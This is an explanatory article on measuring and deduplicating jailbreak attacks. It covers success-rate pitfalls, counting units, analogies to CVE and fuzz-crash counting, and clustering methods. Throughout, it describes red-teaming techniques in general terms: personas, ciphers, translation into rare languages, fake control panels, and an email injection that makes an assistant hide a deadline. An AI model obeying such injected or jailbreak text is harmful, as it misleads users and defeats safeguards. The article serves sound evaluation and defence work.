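# Counting distinct jailbreaks: deduplicating and clustering attack strategies

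## Why can the number of successful jailbreaks mislead?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as writing malware or giving instructions for a weapon. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests, and they may add separate filters that scan its inputs and outputs. People testing a model or trying to misuse it can often find wordings that get past both the training and the filters, and reports on such tests tend to lead with the number of wordings that succeeded.

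Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) defines it as an input that leads a language model to set aside its instructions. The attacker can type the input directly, or plant it in an email, web page or file that the model later reads for someone else (an indirect prompt injection). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, gives an example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

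### Red-teaming, judges and success rates

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. Some developers pay people to do this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a bounty programme that gave participants access to a defended model and a set of target questions. Participants earned more for each question they got the model to answer, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. The organisers wanted universal jailbreaks, which they defined as a single technique that works on all the questions. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as that of a model without safeguards.

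Programs can also carry out attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) credits Perez and colleagues with pioneering the use of one language model to red-team another. In PAIR, a method that many later studies use as a baseline, an attacking model rewrites a harmful request, reads the target's reply, and tries again.

Researchers then have to judge whether each attack worked. They may use human reviewers, a list of refusal phrases, a program that checks what an agent did, or another language model, and the choice greatly affects the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases if any reply without a refusal phrase counted, but in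 2.7% if a language model had to find the answer specific and convincing. On one target, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

Human and automatic judges can also disagree within the same tournament. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports on one in which a code-analysis tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks, and the human judges awarded no points against one of the five defending models.

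Results are usually summarized by the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts or by another denominator that the study states. In the Arena, each try counted as an attempt, and participants chose which tries to submit for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by the roughly 272,000 attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead gives 12.8%.

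### The units one can count

After choosing a judge and a denominator, evaluators must still decide what counts as one attack. The possible definitions range from narrow to broad, and each broader definition groups together some attacks that the previous one counts separately.

| Unit | One item is | What pushes the count up |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | a single try | time, or a script left running |
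| Submission | a try that the attacker hands in for judging | willingness to submit doubtful tries |
| Success | a submission that the judge accepts | repeating whatever works |
| Distinct text | a prompt worded unlike any other | small edits |
| Template | a fixed text frame that takes different requests | a new frame, even for an old idea |
| Strategy | the idea by which an attack works, whatever the wording | a new idea, or a finer notion of "idea" |
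| Weakness | a cause of failure that a single repair would remove | another flaw in the safeguards |

Chen and colleagues found that the number of attacks falls sharply when similar ones are grouped together. They studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts by submitting text. The game's database holds 563,349 attack records. Ignoring capital letters and spacing leaves 271,378 distinct texts, and grouping texts that read as edited copies of one another leaves 121,226 families. The number of families is still far from a count of strategies, because one strategy can span several families. For instance, two of the texts that players copied most are in different families, although both rely on a long block of repeated characters, which leads the model to treat the defender's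 opening instruction as unrelated text.

Software can count the lower levels, but counting strategies requires judgement. Weaknesses can't be identified from the prompts alone, because a weakness is defined by how the safeguards respond to a repair.

### Two invented models

Suppose models A and B each face 10,000 attempts, with the same requests and the same judge. Against A, 1,000 attempts succeed, all from 3 strategies. Against B, 40 succeed, from 20 strategies. B looks 25 times safer by success rate (0.4% versus 10%), but A looks almost seven times safer by number of successful strategies.

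If each strategy exploits one weakness and the successes divide evenly among strategies, A's developer needs three repairs to stop all 1,000 recorded successes. Three repairs to B would stop only 6 of its 40 successes, and its developer would need 17 more repairs to stop the other 34. The success count is therefore a poor guide to the amount of work ahead, but it does help developers decide what to repair first. If 900 of A's successes came from one strategy, A's developer would start with the weakness that strategy exploits.

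An attacker who needs only one way in has little use for the number of strategies. What matters is the chance of getting through before patience or money runs out. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attacker needs seven attempts for slightly better than even odds of success at A's rate of 10%, and 173 at B's rate of 0.4%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe real attackers, who learn from their failures, but it is clear enough that the attacker prefers A today. Once both developers have made three repairs, the attacker prefers B. Neither rate matters to someone who has already found a working prompt on a forum.

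The even split and the one-to-one match with weaknesses are simplifications, and the match in particular needs its own evidence. Experiments do show what a defender can miss by looking only at the most successful version of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried PAIR's three standard templates on 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best template, an appeal to authority, got 69 requests through. The three together got 88 through, so a developer who blocked only the best one would leave at least 19 requests open to the others. The gap was similar for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then asks the harmful question in it. Its best setting succeeded on 81 requests, and all 36 settings together succeeded on all 100.

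### How counts grow without new ideas

A single template can produce as many successes as there are requests to put in it. Dziemian and colleagues searched the Arena's successful attacks for groups that worked across scenarios with only minor changes in wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a fake control panel. This approach worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three other groups also came from one participant each. Across the whole contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

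The organisers removed exact copies by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, but a copy with one character changed passes that check. They acknowledge that some participants may have submitted many attempts that follow one strategy. They left those in because they did not know the right way to remove them.

A count of successful jailbreaks includes repeats that add no new idea, because people reuse attacks that work and copy them from one another. The game Tensor Trust shows each player the full text of every attack on their account. Chen and colleagues found that, within a week, players used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them against somebody else. The rate was 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. It was 1.0% for near-misses, where the model's reply opened with "access granted" but the game still scored a failure. Of the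 successful attacks that got the model to grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had earlier received from another player.

Prize rules also affect which prompts people submit. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could take the money by finding a shorter one. That probably encourages people to trim prompts that already work, and every trimmed version is another distinct text. Even without such a rule, attackers concentrate on familiar strategies. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), one family of strategies, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51.0% of the adversarial dialogues.

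Some successes come from repeating a request, without any strategy. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each, with an ordinary setting for the randomness of its replies. Their language-model judge had found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 it found at least one success for half the requests. The researchers' own informal, subjective reading put the share at about 42%.

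Combining every set of tactics with every request quickly produces a large number of prompts. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) applied 912 sets of tactics from one public collection to each of 125 harmful requests from another, which produced 114,000 prompts. The paper's description of its method mentions 28,000 requests, but only 125 unique ones remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Keeping all 28,000 would have raised the total to about 25.5 million prompts without adding any tactics.

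Only some of these prompts work, but at any given success rate, the number of successes grows with the number of requests. Even 912 overstates the variety, because each of the 912 sets combines several tactics and the sets overlap. Two tactics, role-play and wrapping the request in a plausible context, account for most of the effective combinations.

### When two success rates measure different things

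Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate, which doesn't rise merely because a contest ran longer. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates from different red-teaming exercises often can't be compared either. They treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, on requests from a certain population, succeeds by a certain criterion. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate measures its own probability well. They find red-teaming papers making comparisons much like setting two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on an old one, which a medical researcher would not do.

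One published study compared two attacks on a version of Llama 2. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, had a 31% success rate. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had an 89% success rate. But the study drew one response per request for the first attack, while for the second it drew 392 (49 settings, eight responses each) and kept the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Because the first rate measures success in one try and the second measures success with 392, the gap between them can't establish which attack is better.

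Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can do by sending 160 unmodified requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one response a successful jailbreak. An earlier survey of 17 jailbreak methods had reported an 88% success rate for the best method on that model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

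The count can be too high if it includes answers to requests that break no rule. The same survey counted answers to ten "political activities" requests as breaches of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the requests against the policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

Judges can distort a comparison even if they are equally accurate on both models. Write *α* for the true success rate, *t* for the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and *f* for the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The expected measured rate is then

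*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

Suppose two models both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%. On the first model's replies, the judge counts 76% of true successes and 16% of failures as successes. On the second model's replies, it counts 90% and 30%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, but the measured success rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

The paper's objection does not apply to red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible, where one good example is enough. It applies to any comparison of totals, including totals of strategies. A strategy counts only after a judge has accepted at least one prompt that uses it, so a lenient judge or a longer contest can raise the total. The 3 and the 20 in the invented example are comparable because both models were tested with the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

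## When do two jailbreaks count as the same one?

Two evaluators can count different numbers of attacks in the same set of successful prompts because they disagree about which prompts are versions of one another. They might use any of four tests: whether two prompts have the same text, the same template or the same strategy, or whether one change to the safeguards would stop both.

### Six attacks counted four ways

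Suppose six prompts succeed against a model that has refusal training and a filter that reads users' messages.

- A asks the model to play a film character who answers every question, and has someone ask the character for malware.
- B is A with a few synonyms swapped in.
- C is A with a request about card fraud in place of the malware.
- D also asks for malware through fiction, but in a newly written scene with another character.
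- E puts the malware request in a simple cipher and tells the model to decode it and answer.
- F does the same with a different cipher and freshly written instructions.

| Test | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, exact match | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| Same text, ignoring small edits | AB, C, D, E, F | 5 |
| Same template | ABC, D, E, F | 4 |
| Same strategy | ABCD, EF | 2 |
| Same repair | ABCD, EF, or all six together | 2 or 1 |

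The last row depends on which repairs the developer makes. Training the model to refuse harmful requests inside fiction might stop A to D, and decoding ciphers before the filter reads the message might stop E and F, which makes two repairs. But a single new filter that reads the model's replies and blocks malware and fraud instructions might stop all six.

An exact text match is easy to check and requires no judgment, but it counts every edited copy as a new attack. It can also miss differences between attacks, since the same text may jailbreak two models for different reasons.

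If what matters is the idea, the template test is wrong to separate D from A. It can also merge too much. If somebody puts a ciphered request into A's frame, the test counts the result as another copy of A, although it combines two ideas. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a shortcut between the text and template tests, which counts a prompt as an instance of a known jailbreak if its first 150 characters match one of 76 on a list. This was good enough for finding prompts with inconsistent dates in a dataset, but as a way of counting attacks, it would miss a copy with a rewritten first line and merge two prompts that share only a stock opening.

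Grouping by strategy requires people to agree on what the strategies are. An evaluator could reasonably list two ciphers as two strategies, or put all six attacks under "disguising the request". McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, complains that two analysts cannot agree whether a "Do Anything Now" prompt, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, is the same kind of attack as white text hidden on a white page in a résumé. McHugh instead describes every injection by seven components, including the innocent-looking document that carries it, the means of hiding it, the part that gets around the model's restrictions, and the instruction itself. Two injections can then have the same structure even if they share no words. Under this scheme, the persona gets around restrictions and the white text is a means of hiding, so they are different components, and one attack could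 use both.

McHugh also wants labels to reflect what the attacker is trying to make the system do. That is useful for tracking criminals, but grouping by goal alone would put C on its own and the other five together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) categorizes the harmful outcome, which it calls the hazard, separately from the mechanism of the attack, and any mechanism can serve any hazard.

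The repair test comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but someone has to choose a repair and try it. People in software security have used a version of it for years.

### How the CVE Program counts flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs a public catalogue that gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier, so that the people who find, fix and track flaws know they mean the same one. The catalogue had about 140,000 entries by August 2020 (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2020). If one flaw gets two identifiers, organisations waste time and money on a problem they have already dealt with.

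In early 2016 the programme still counted by "vulnerability type", which combined how an attack works with the mistake that makes it possible. Two buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold, shared an identifier if they were in the same version of a product. A flaw that exposed files outside a permitted folder got a different identifier because it was a different type.

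In *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, HSSEDI proposed ignoring a flaw's type and counting flaws as separate if they can be fixed independently. The security community had never agreed on whether to define type by cause, impact or method of attack, and working out the type took research that many of those involved were unwilling to do. HSSEDI expected the change to cut processing time by about 10%.

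Under the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, as they stood in 2018, two bugs counted as separate if someone could write a code fix for one without fixing the other, even if the vendor fixed both together. If it was unclear whether this was possible, the bugs counted as one.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, keep this test and deal with several hard cases:

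- If one error causes harm only when another error occurs, the two count as one vulnerability. The example in the rules is a buffer overflow that happens only after an integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage.
- Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. If nobody is sure whether they share it, each should get its own.
- If a fix is incomplete, the remaining problem may keep the old identifier or get a new one.

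Even so, the rules leave the meaning of "independently fixable" to the judgement of the organisations that assign identifiers.

HSSEDI's complaint about types also applies to jailbreak strategies, because taxonomies of jailbreaks can also sort by cause, effect or method. The CVE Program found a way to count software flaws without solving this problem. Its method works because software flaws usually have an identifiable fix.

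### Crashes and bugs

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so researchers remove duplicates before counting bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) checked how well the usual shortcuts for removing duplicates match the bugs that developers fixed.

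One shortcut is to compare the routes that inputs take through the program. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as "unique" if its route includes a step that no earlier crash took, or lacks a step that every earlier crash took. The other, stack hashing, compares the chain of function calls active at the moment of each crash. Two crashes count as the same if the last few functions in the chain match, usually three to five.

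To test these shortcuts, Klees and colleagues needed to know the true cause of each crash. They ran AFL and a variant called AFLFast on an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility whose developers had since fixed most of its bugs. This produced 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique within their own runs under AFL's rule. The researchers then built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source files, and ran every input on every version. They attributed two inputs to the same bug if the same fix stopped both from crashing.

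This only works if each fix is real and deals with one bug. A change to a program can hide a crash by accident, so the researchers added tools that report memory errors even if the program keeps running. They also read each fix and split one large batch of changes into five fixes.

Nine bug fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the 57,142 inputs, so AFL's rule had overstated the number of bugs more than 6,000-fold. Stack hashing did much better but still overstated it 66-fold, with 595 distinct hashes for the nine bugs. One bug produced 362 of those hashes.

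Stack hashing also put different bugs under the same hash. This happened with about 16% of the hashes, so keeping one crash per hash could have discarded a crash with a different cause. Deduplication could have removed one bug from the results, because that bug had only two crashing inputs and both had hashes that also appeared with other bugs.

The shortcuts also affected comparisons between tools. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). Three of the nine bugs accounted for about 98% of the inputs, so a fuzzer could produce thousands more crashes without finding a new bug.

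All these results come from one program, and Klees and colleagues call it an open question whether other programs behave the same way. They cite a study of different programs by van Tonder and colleagues, which also found that both shortcuts over-count.

Making the shortcut coarser or finer mostly exchanges one error for the other. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes a coarse hash that uses only function names and tends to group dissimilar crashes. A finer hash adds line numbers and covers the whole chain of calls. The extra detail avoids some false merges but makes it more likely that one bug will be counted as several. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) still prefers stack traces to AFL's rule, but notes that they fail if the crash corrupts the record of calls.

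### A model has no line of code to patch

Klees and colleagues' warning applies to jailbreaks, but their method is harder to transfer. Prompts that look different can exploit the same weakness, and prompts that look alike can exploit different ones, so a grouping based on wording needs to be checked against something else. Klees and colleagues could check their groupings against small fixes that developers had already written. Developers usually change a model by training it further, which adjusts many parameters at once and may alter its behaviour on unrelated prompts, so nobody can identify the part of the change that removed only one weakness.

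The word "repair" is itself ambiguous. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, such as input filtering, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. By that standard, many defences against jailbreaks are mitigations. Under the CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should normally not count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. Read strictly, this would leave many jailbreaks that get past a filter without an identifier, although the rules forbid refusing one merely because the product uses AI.

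If mitigations do count as repairs, the number of weaknesses depends on how narrow the repair is. A very narrow repair blocks one exact prompt. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch widely circulated ones. Under that kind of repair, A and B exploit two weaknesses, since blocking A's exact text leaves B working.

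In other cases, there may be no repair. McHugh cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that current language models have no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so the risk of prompt injection may never go away entirely. Every prompt injection could then count as an instance of the same weakness. Similarly, if there is no secure way to use a shared software specification, the CVE Program assigns one identifier to all the products that follow it. Grouping this way makes sense for a catalogue, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to work on next.

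Crashes are also more clear-cut than jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, observes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Suppose retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 15% per try. If tries are independent, ten tries still have about an 80% chance of at least one success. Whether the retraining "stopped" the attack depends on a threshold someone has to choose.

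The repair test can still work despite these problems if evaluators state the repair in advance. They would apply it to a copy of the system, run every stored attack many times before and after, and group the attacks whose success rates fall below a chosen threshold. They would also have to check that the system still answers harmless requests. Otherwise, a repair that made the system refuse everything would stop every attack, and all jailbreaks would count as one. Outsiders can't do most of this with a closed model. They can group prompts by strategy, but experiments are needed to show whether one repair stops a whole group.

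### Attacks made of several parts

So far each of the invented attacks has had one idea. Real attacks often have several, and FAR.AI's vocabulary is helpful for describing them. Timm and colleagues call each building block a primitive and a combination of two or more a composite. Once the attacker has fixed every detail, such as which data format to use, the result is a variant, which is the thing they actually run and score. Their collection has 67 primitives:

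- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. One presents a fictitious technical book with gaps for the model to fill in.
- 21 augmentations, which support the attack without carrying the request, such as a persona or invented earlier turns in which the model complied.
- 17 transforms, which change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning text into an image.
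- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

A variant in their tests has one core strategy, any set of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. They allow only one transform because a chain of them tends to produce prompts that the model can't read. If every such combination were valid, the total would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion,

where 18 and 7 include the option of using no transform or no follow-up. Timm and colleagues leave out invalid combinations and still get more than 100 million variants. Most of the growth comes from the augmentations, each of which an attacker can switch on or off. If all combinations were valid, a 22nd augmentation would double the number of variants while adding one idea. Timm and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the cost of breaking a model, by discounting successful variants that share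 primitives.

Naming the strategy of a single variant is harder, because the attack may need several primitives to succeed. Take an invented attack with four primitives: the book with gaps, an expert persona, a cipher and a follow-up that asks for more detail. Perhaps the filter would have caught the request without the cipher, the model would have refused without the persona, and the first answer would have been too vague to count without the follow-up. In that case, the book could be called the strategy because it carries the request, but the attack fails if any of the four is removed, so its success can't be credited to one primitive alone.

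The answer can also depend on the target. On a model without an input filter, the cipher may contribute nothing. McHugh mentions tests of ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a harmful request and then nests it inside an ordinary task such as completing code. Nesting alone worked very well against GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, but not against the chat versions of Llama 2. An evaluator who tested only the first two could easily have called nesting the whole strategy.

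Evaluators can count composites in at least three ways. One is to classify each attack by its dominant mechanism, as Maple and colleagues do in the MLCommons benchmark, which assigns each attack to exactly one of 17 mechanisms. The categories then don't overlap, their totals add up, and it is easy to see which mechanisms the benchmark covers. But this rule discards an attack's other mechanisms, and for an attack like the one with the book and the cipher, the choice of dominant mechanism is nearly arbitrary. A written convention can help people choose consistently, but it doesn't make the choice informative.

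Another way is to give an attack several labels, as annotators did for most of the conversations in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Role play, for example, appeared 331 times as a component of combined attacks. This keeps the information about each component, but the label counts no longer add up to the number of attacks. Four of the study's families total 1,569 appearances in a dataset of about 1,365 adversarial conversations. Labels also don't show which technique made an attack succeed. The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, which is too small a sample to establish that the pair is more effective than either technique alone.

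The remaining option is to count each combination as a new attack. This has some merit because safeguards that resist every part separately may fail against the parts together, which is why Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations. But if the goal is to count ideas, this option would again count the 100 million variants separately.

These rules can give different counts for the same attacks. Suppose three attacks succeed: the four-part attack, the same attack without its follow-up, and a piece of fiction containing a ciphered request. Counting combinations gives three jailbreaks, and counting labels gives five (book, persona, cipher, follow-up and fiction). The dominant-mechanism rule gives two if "dominant" means the part that carries the request, and one if it means the part that gets past the filter, which is the cipher in all three attacks.

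For finding repairs, using several labels is the best of the three starting points, because the labels show that all three attacks use a cipher and that the filter may be worth fixing first. But the labels shouldn't be counted as distinct jailbreaks. A stricter rule would count a combination as new only if it succeeds where every simpler version fails, much as the CVE Program treats two errors that do harm only together as one vulnerability. The four-part attack has seven simpler versions that keep the book, and it isn't new by this rule because the version without the follow-up also succeeded. Running seven extra tests per attack is practical for the few that succeed, though the evaluators would have to repeat them for each model.

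## How does software find and group similar prompts?

A collection of 100,000 prompts contains about five billion pairs, too many to compare by eye. Evaluators therefore use software to remove copies and suggest groups before people name the strategies. Looser matching can find reworded attacks that exact matching would miss, but it also groups different attacks that only share a subject.

### Exact copies

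A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same code, and with a function such as SHA-256, different texts practically never share one. The software computes a code for every prompt and keeps one prompt per code. It doesn't need to compare prompts in pairs, so it can handle millions of them quickly.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and used exact matching to remove 423,876 of the 868,374 records (48.8%). One group of datasets shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. Where a record had a separable request, they replaced the request with a placeholder and matched only the template. Exact matching can therefore detect that two prompts share a template, if someone has marked where each request begins and ends.

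Hashing misses copies that differ by even one character, so evaluators can undo trivial changes first, but they have to decide which changes are trivial. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful add-ons for AI agents, standardises line endings and removes trailing spaces and surplus blank lines. It leaves capital letters and punctuation unchanged, so it counts a text retyped in capitals as new.

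### Overlapping text

Small edits leave most of a prompt intact, and Jaccard similarity measures how much. The software lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each prompt. If *S* and *T* are the resulting sets for two prompts, then

*J*(*S*, *T*) = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|,

which is the number of sequences the prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 if nothing overlaps.

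The similarity score depends heavily on the length of the prompts and of the word sequences compared. A 20-word prompt has 18 three-word sequences. Replacing a word in the middle changes three of them, so the two versions share 15 of 21 distinct sequences and score 0.71. The same edit to a 100-word prompt gives 0.94. Longer sequences make the measure stricter. *Zyda* (2024), a dataset for training language models, used 13-word sequences to find duplicate documents. A 20-word prompt has only eight of those, and replacing one word in the middle changes all eight, so the score drops to 0. Settings that suit web pages can therefore fail badly on short prompts.

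A template's length also affects whether its copies merge. Suppose an attacker replaces a ten-word request in the middle of a 200-word template with another of the same length. The two prompts have a similarity score of 0.89 when compared by three-word sequences, but with a 30-word template the score is only 0.52. A threshold of 0.8 would merge the first pair and separate the second, although the attacker made the same kind of change in both cases.

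Jaccard similarity can't detect the same idea expressed in different words. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a language model was built, paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can all score low. Of the six invented attacks in the previous section, Jaccard similarity would probably match B, the copy with a few synonyms, to A, but would leave D, the newly written scene, unmatched.

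Computing the score for five billion pairs is slow, so large projects usually estimate it with a method called MinHash:

1. Apply a hash function to every sequence in a prompt, treat the codes as numbers, and keep the smallest.
2. Repeat with other hash functions. The list of smallest numbers is the prompt's signature.
3. Compare two signatures position by position. The share of positions that agree is an estimate of *J*.

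This works because every sequence in the two prompts combined is equally likely to get the smallest number. The signatures agree at a position only if the sequence with the smallest number is in both prompts, which has probability *J* = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|. With *k* hash functions, the standard error is √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, used 64 functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 when *J* is 0.5.

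Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still five billion pairs of them. The usual answer is to cut each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and look only at pairs that agree on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity *s* passes with probability

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With SomaliWeb's 16 bands of four, a pair passes 99.98% of the time at a similarity of 0.8, 64% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.2. (The paper gives slightly lower values for the first two, which don't follow from its formula.) The software then computes the exact similarity of each pair that passed and keeps those at 0.8 or above. This removes false matches but can't recover pairs that never shared a band.

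### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To recognise a paraphrase, software needs some representation of meaning. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

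where the numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The value is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Evaluators then choose a threshold above which two texts count as similar. Each embedding model needs its own threshold, because models give the same pair of texts different similarity scores. The results also depend on which text evaluators embed. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a project that collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations, used a similarity threshold of 0.75 to compare written definitions of the tactics. Definitions leave out most of the harmful request, but a person or model must first read each prompt and describe its tactic.

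Two prompts can also have embeddings that are far apart when they don't differ in any important way. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write varied attacks and rewarded it for distance between embeddings. The model could easily earn this reward by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length.

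### From similar pairs to groups

A list of similar pairs doesn't yet give a count. Suppose three prompts have these cosine similarities: A–B 0.85, B–C 0.84 and A–C 0.62. (They are new examples, unrelated to the earlier A, B and C.)

The simplest method is to find connected components. Every prompt starts in its own group. Whenever the similarity between two prompts reaches the threshold, the software merges their groups. The groups left at the end are the clusters. *Zyda* and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), another project on training data, clustered duplicate documents this way.

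At a similarity threshold of 0.8, prompt A joins B and B joins C, so all three form one cluster, even though the similarity between A and C is well below 0.8. At 0.9, there are three clusters. Linking A to C through B is called chaining, and it gets worse as chains grow. In a contest where people keep modifying each other's prompts, a series of small edits could connect two attacks with nothing in common. If the software then keeps only one prompt per cluster, at least one of those attacks disappears from the data.

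One way to limit chaining is to compare every prompt with a single member of each group. Chen and colleagues measured similarity to the founder of each family in their Tensor Trust data. The grouping then depends on which prompt is the founder. Suppose B is similar to both A and C, but A and C are not similar to each other. If A is the founder, B joins it and C starts a second family, but if B is the founder, all three belong together.

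K-means works differently, and the evaluator has to choose the number of clusters, *k*, before it starts:

1. Place *k* centres among the embeddings, often at random.
2. Assign each prompt to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the prompts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The procedure is designed to minimise the total squared distance between prompts and their centres, Σ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*₍ᵢ₎‖², where *μ*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre assigned to prompt *i*. It always returns the requested number of clusters, *k*. For the three prompts, *k* = 2 groups A with B and leaves C alone, but only because 0.85 is slightly more than 0.84. The evaluator cannot choose *k* by finding the smallest total, because the lowest possible total never rises as *k* grows and reaches zero when every prompt has its own centre.

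Whoever runs k-means chooses the number of clusters, so it returns 15 types of prompt only because someone asked for 15. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding assistants, used 15 clusters to describe how users phrase their requests. That is reasonable for a summary, but it doesn't measure how many styles exist.

Evaluators can compare several values of *k* using the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all prompts. A high score means the clusters are compact and well separated, though they may be separated by topic rather than attack strategy.

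DBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance. It needs a distance *ε* and a minimum number of neighbours *m*:

1. Call a prompt a core prompt if at least *m* prompts, including itself, lie within *ε* of it.
2. Start a cluster from any unassigned core prompt and add everything within *ε*.
3. Whenever an added prompt is also a core prompt, add everything within *ε* of it too.
4. When the cluster stops growing, start another. Label anything that no core prompt reaches as noise.

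*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used it on injections collected from real sources, with *ε* = 0.4 in cosine distance (1 minus the similarity). With *ε* = 0.2, the three invented prompts form one cluster if *m* is 3, because B is then a core prompt. If *m* is 4, all three are noise and there are no clusters. So the count still depends on the evaluator's settings, though less directly than in k-means.

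DBSCAN can label a prompt as noise because it is unlike any other, but that prompt may be the only example of a new strategy. Evaluators who use DBSCAN to count strategies should therefore read the prompts labeled as noise instead of discarding them.

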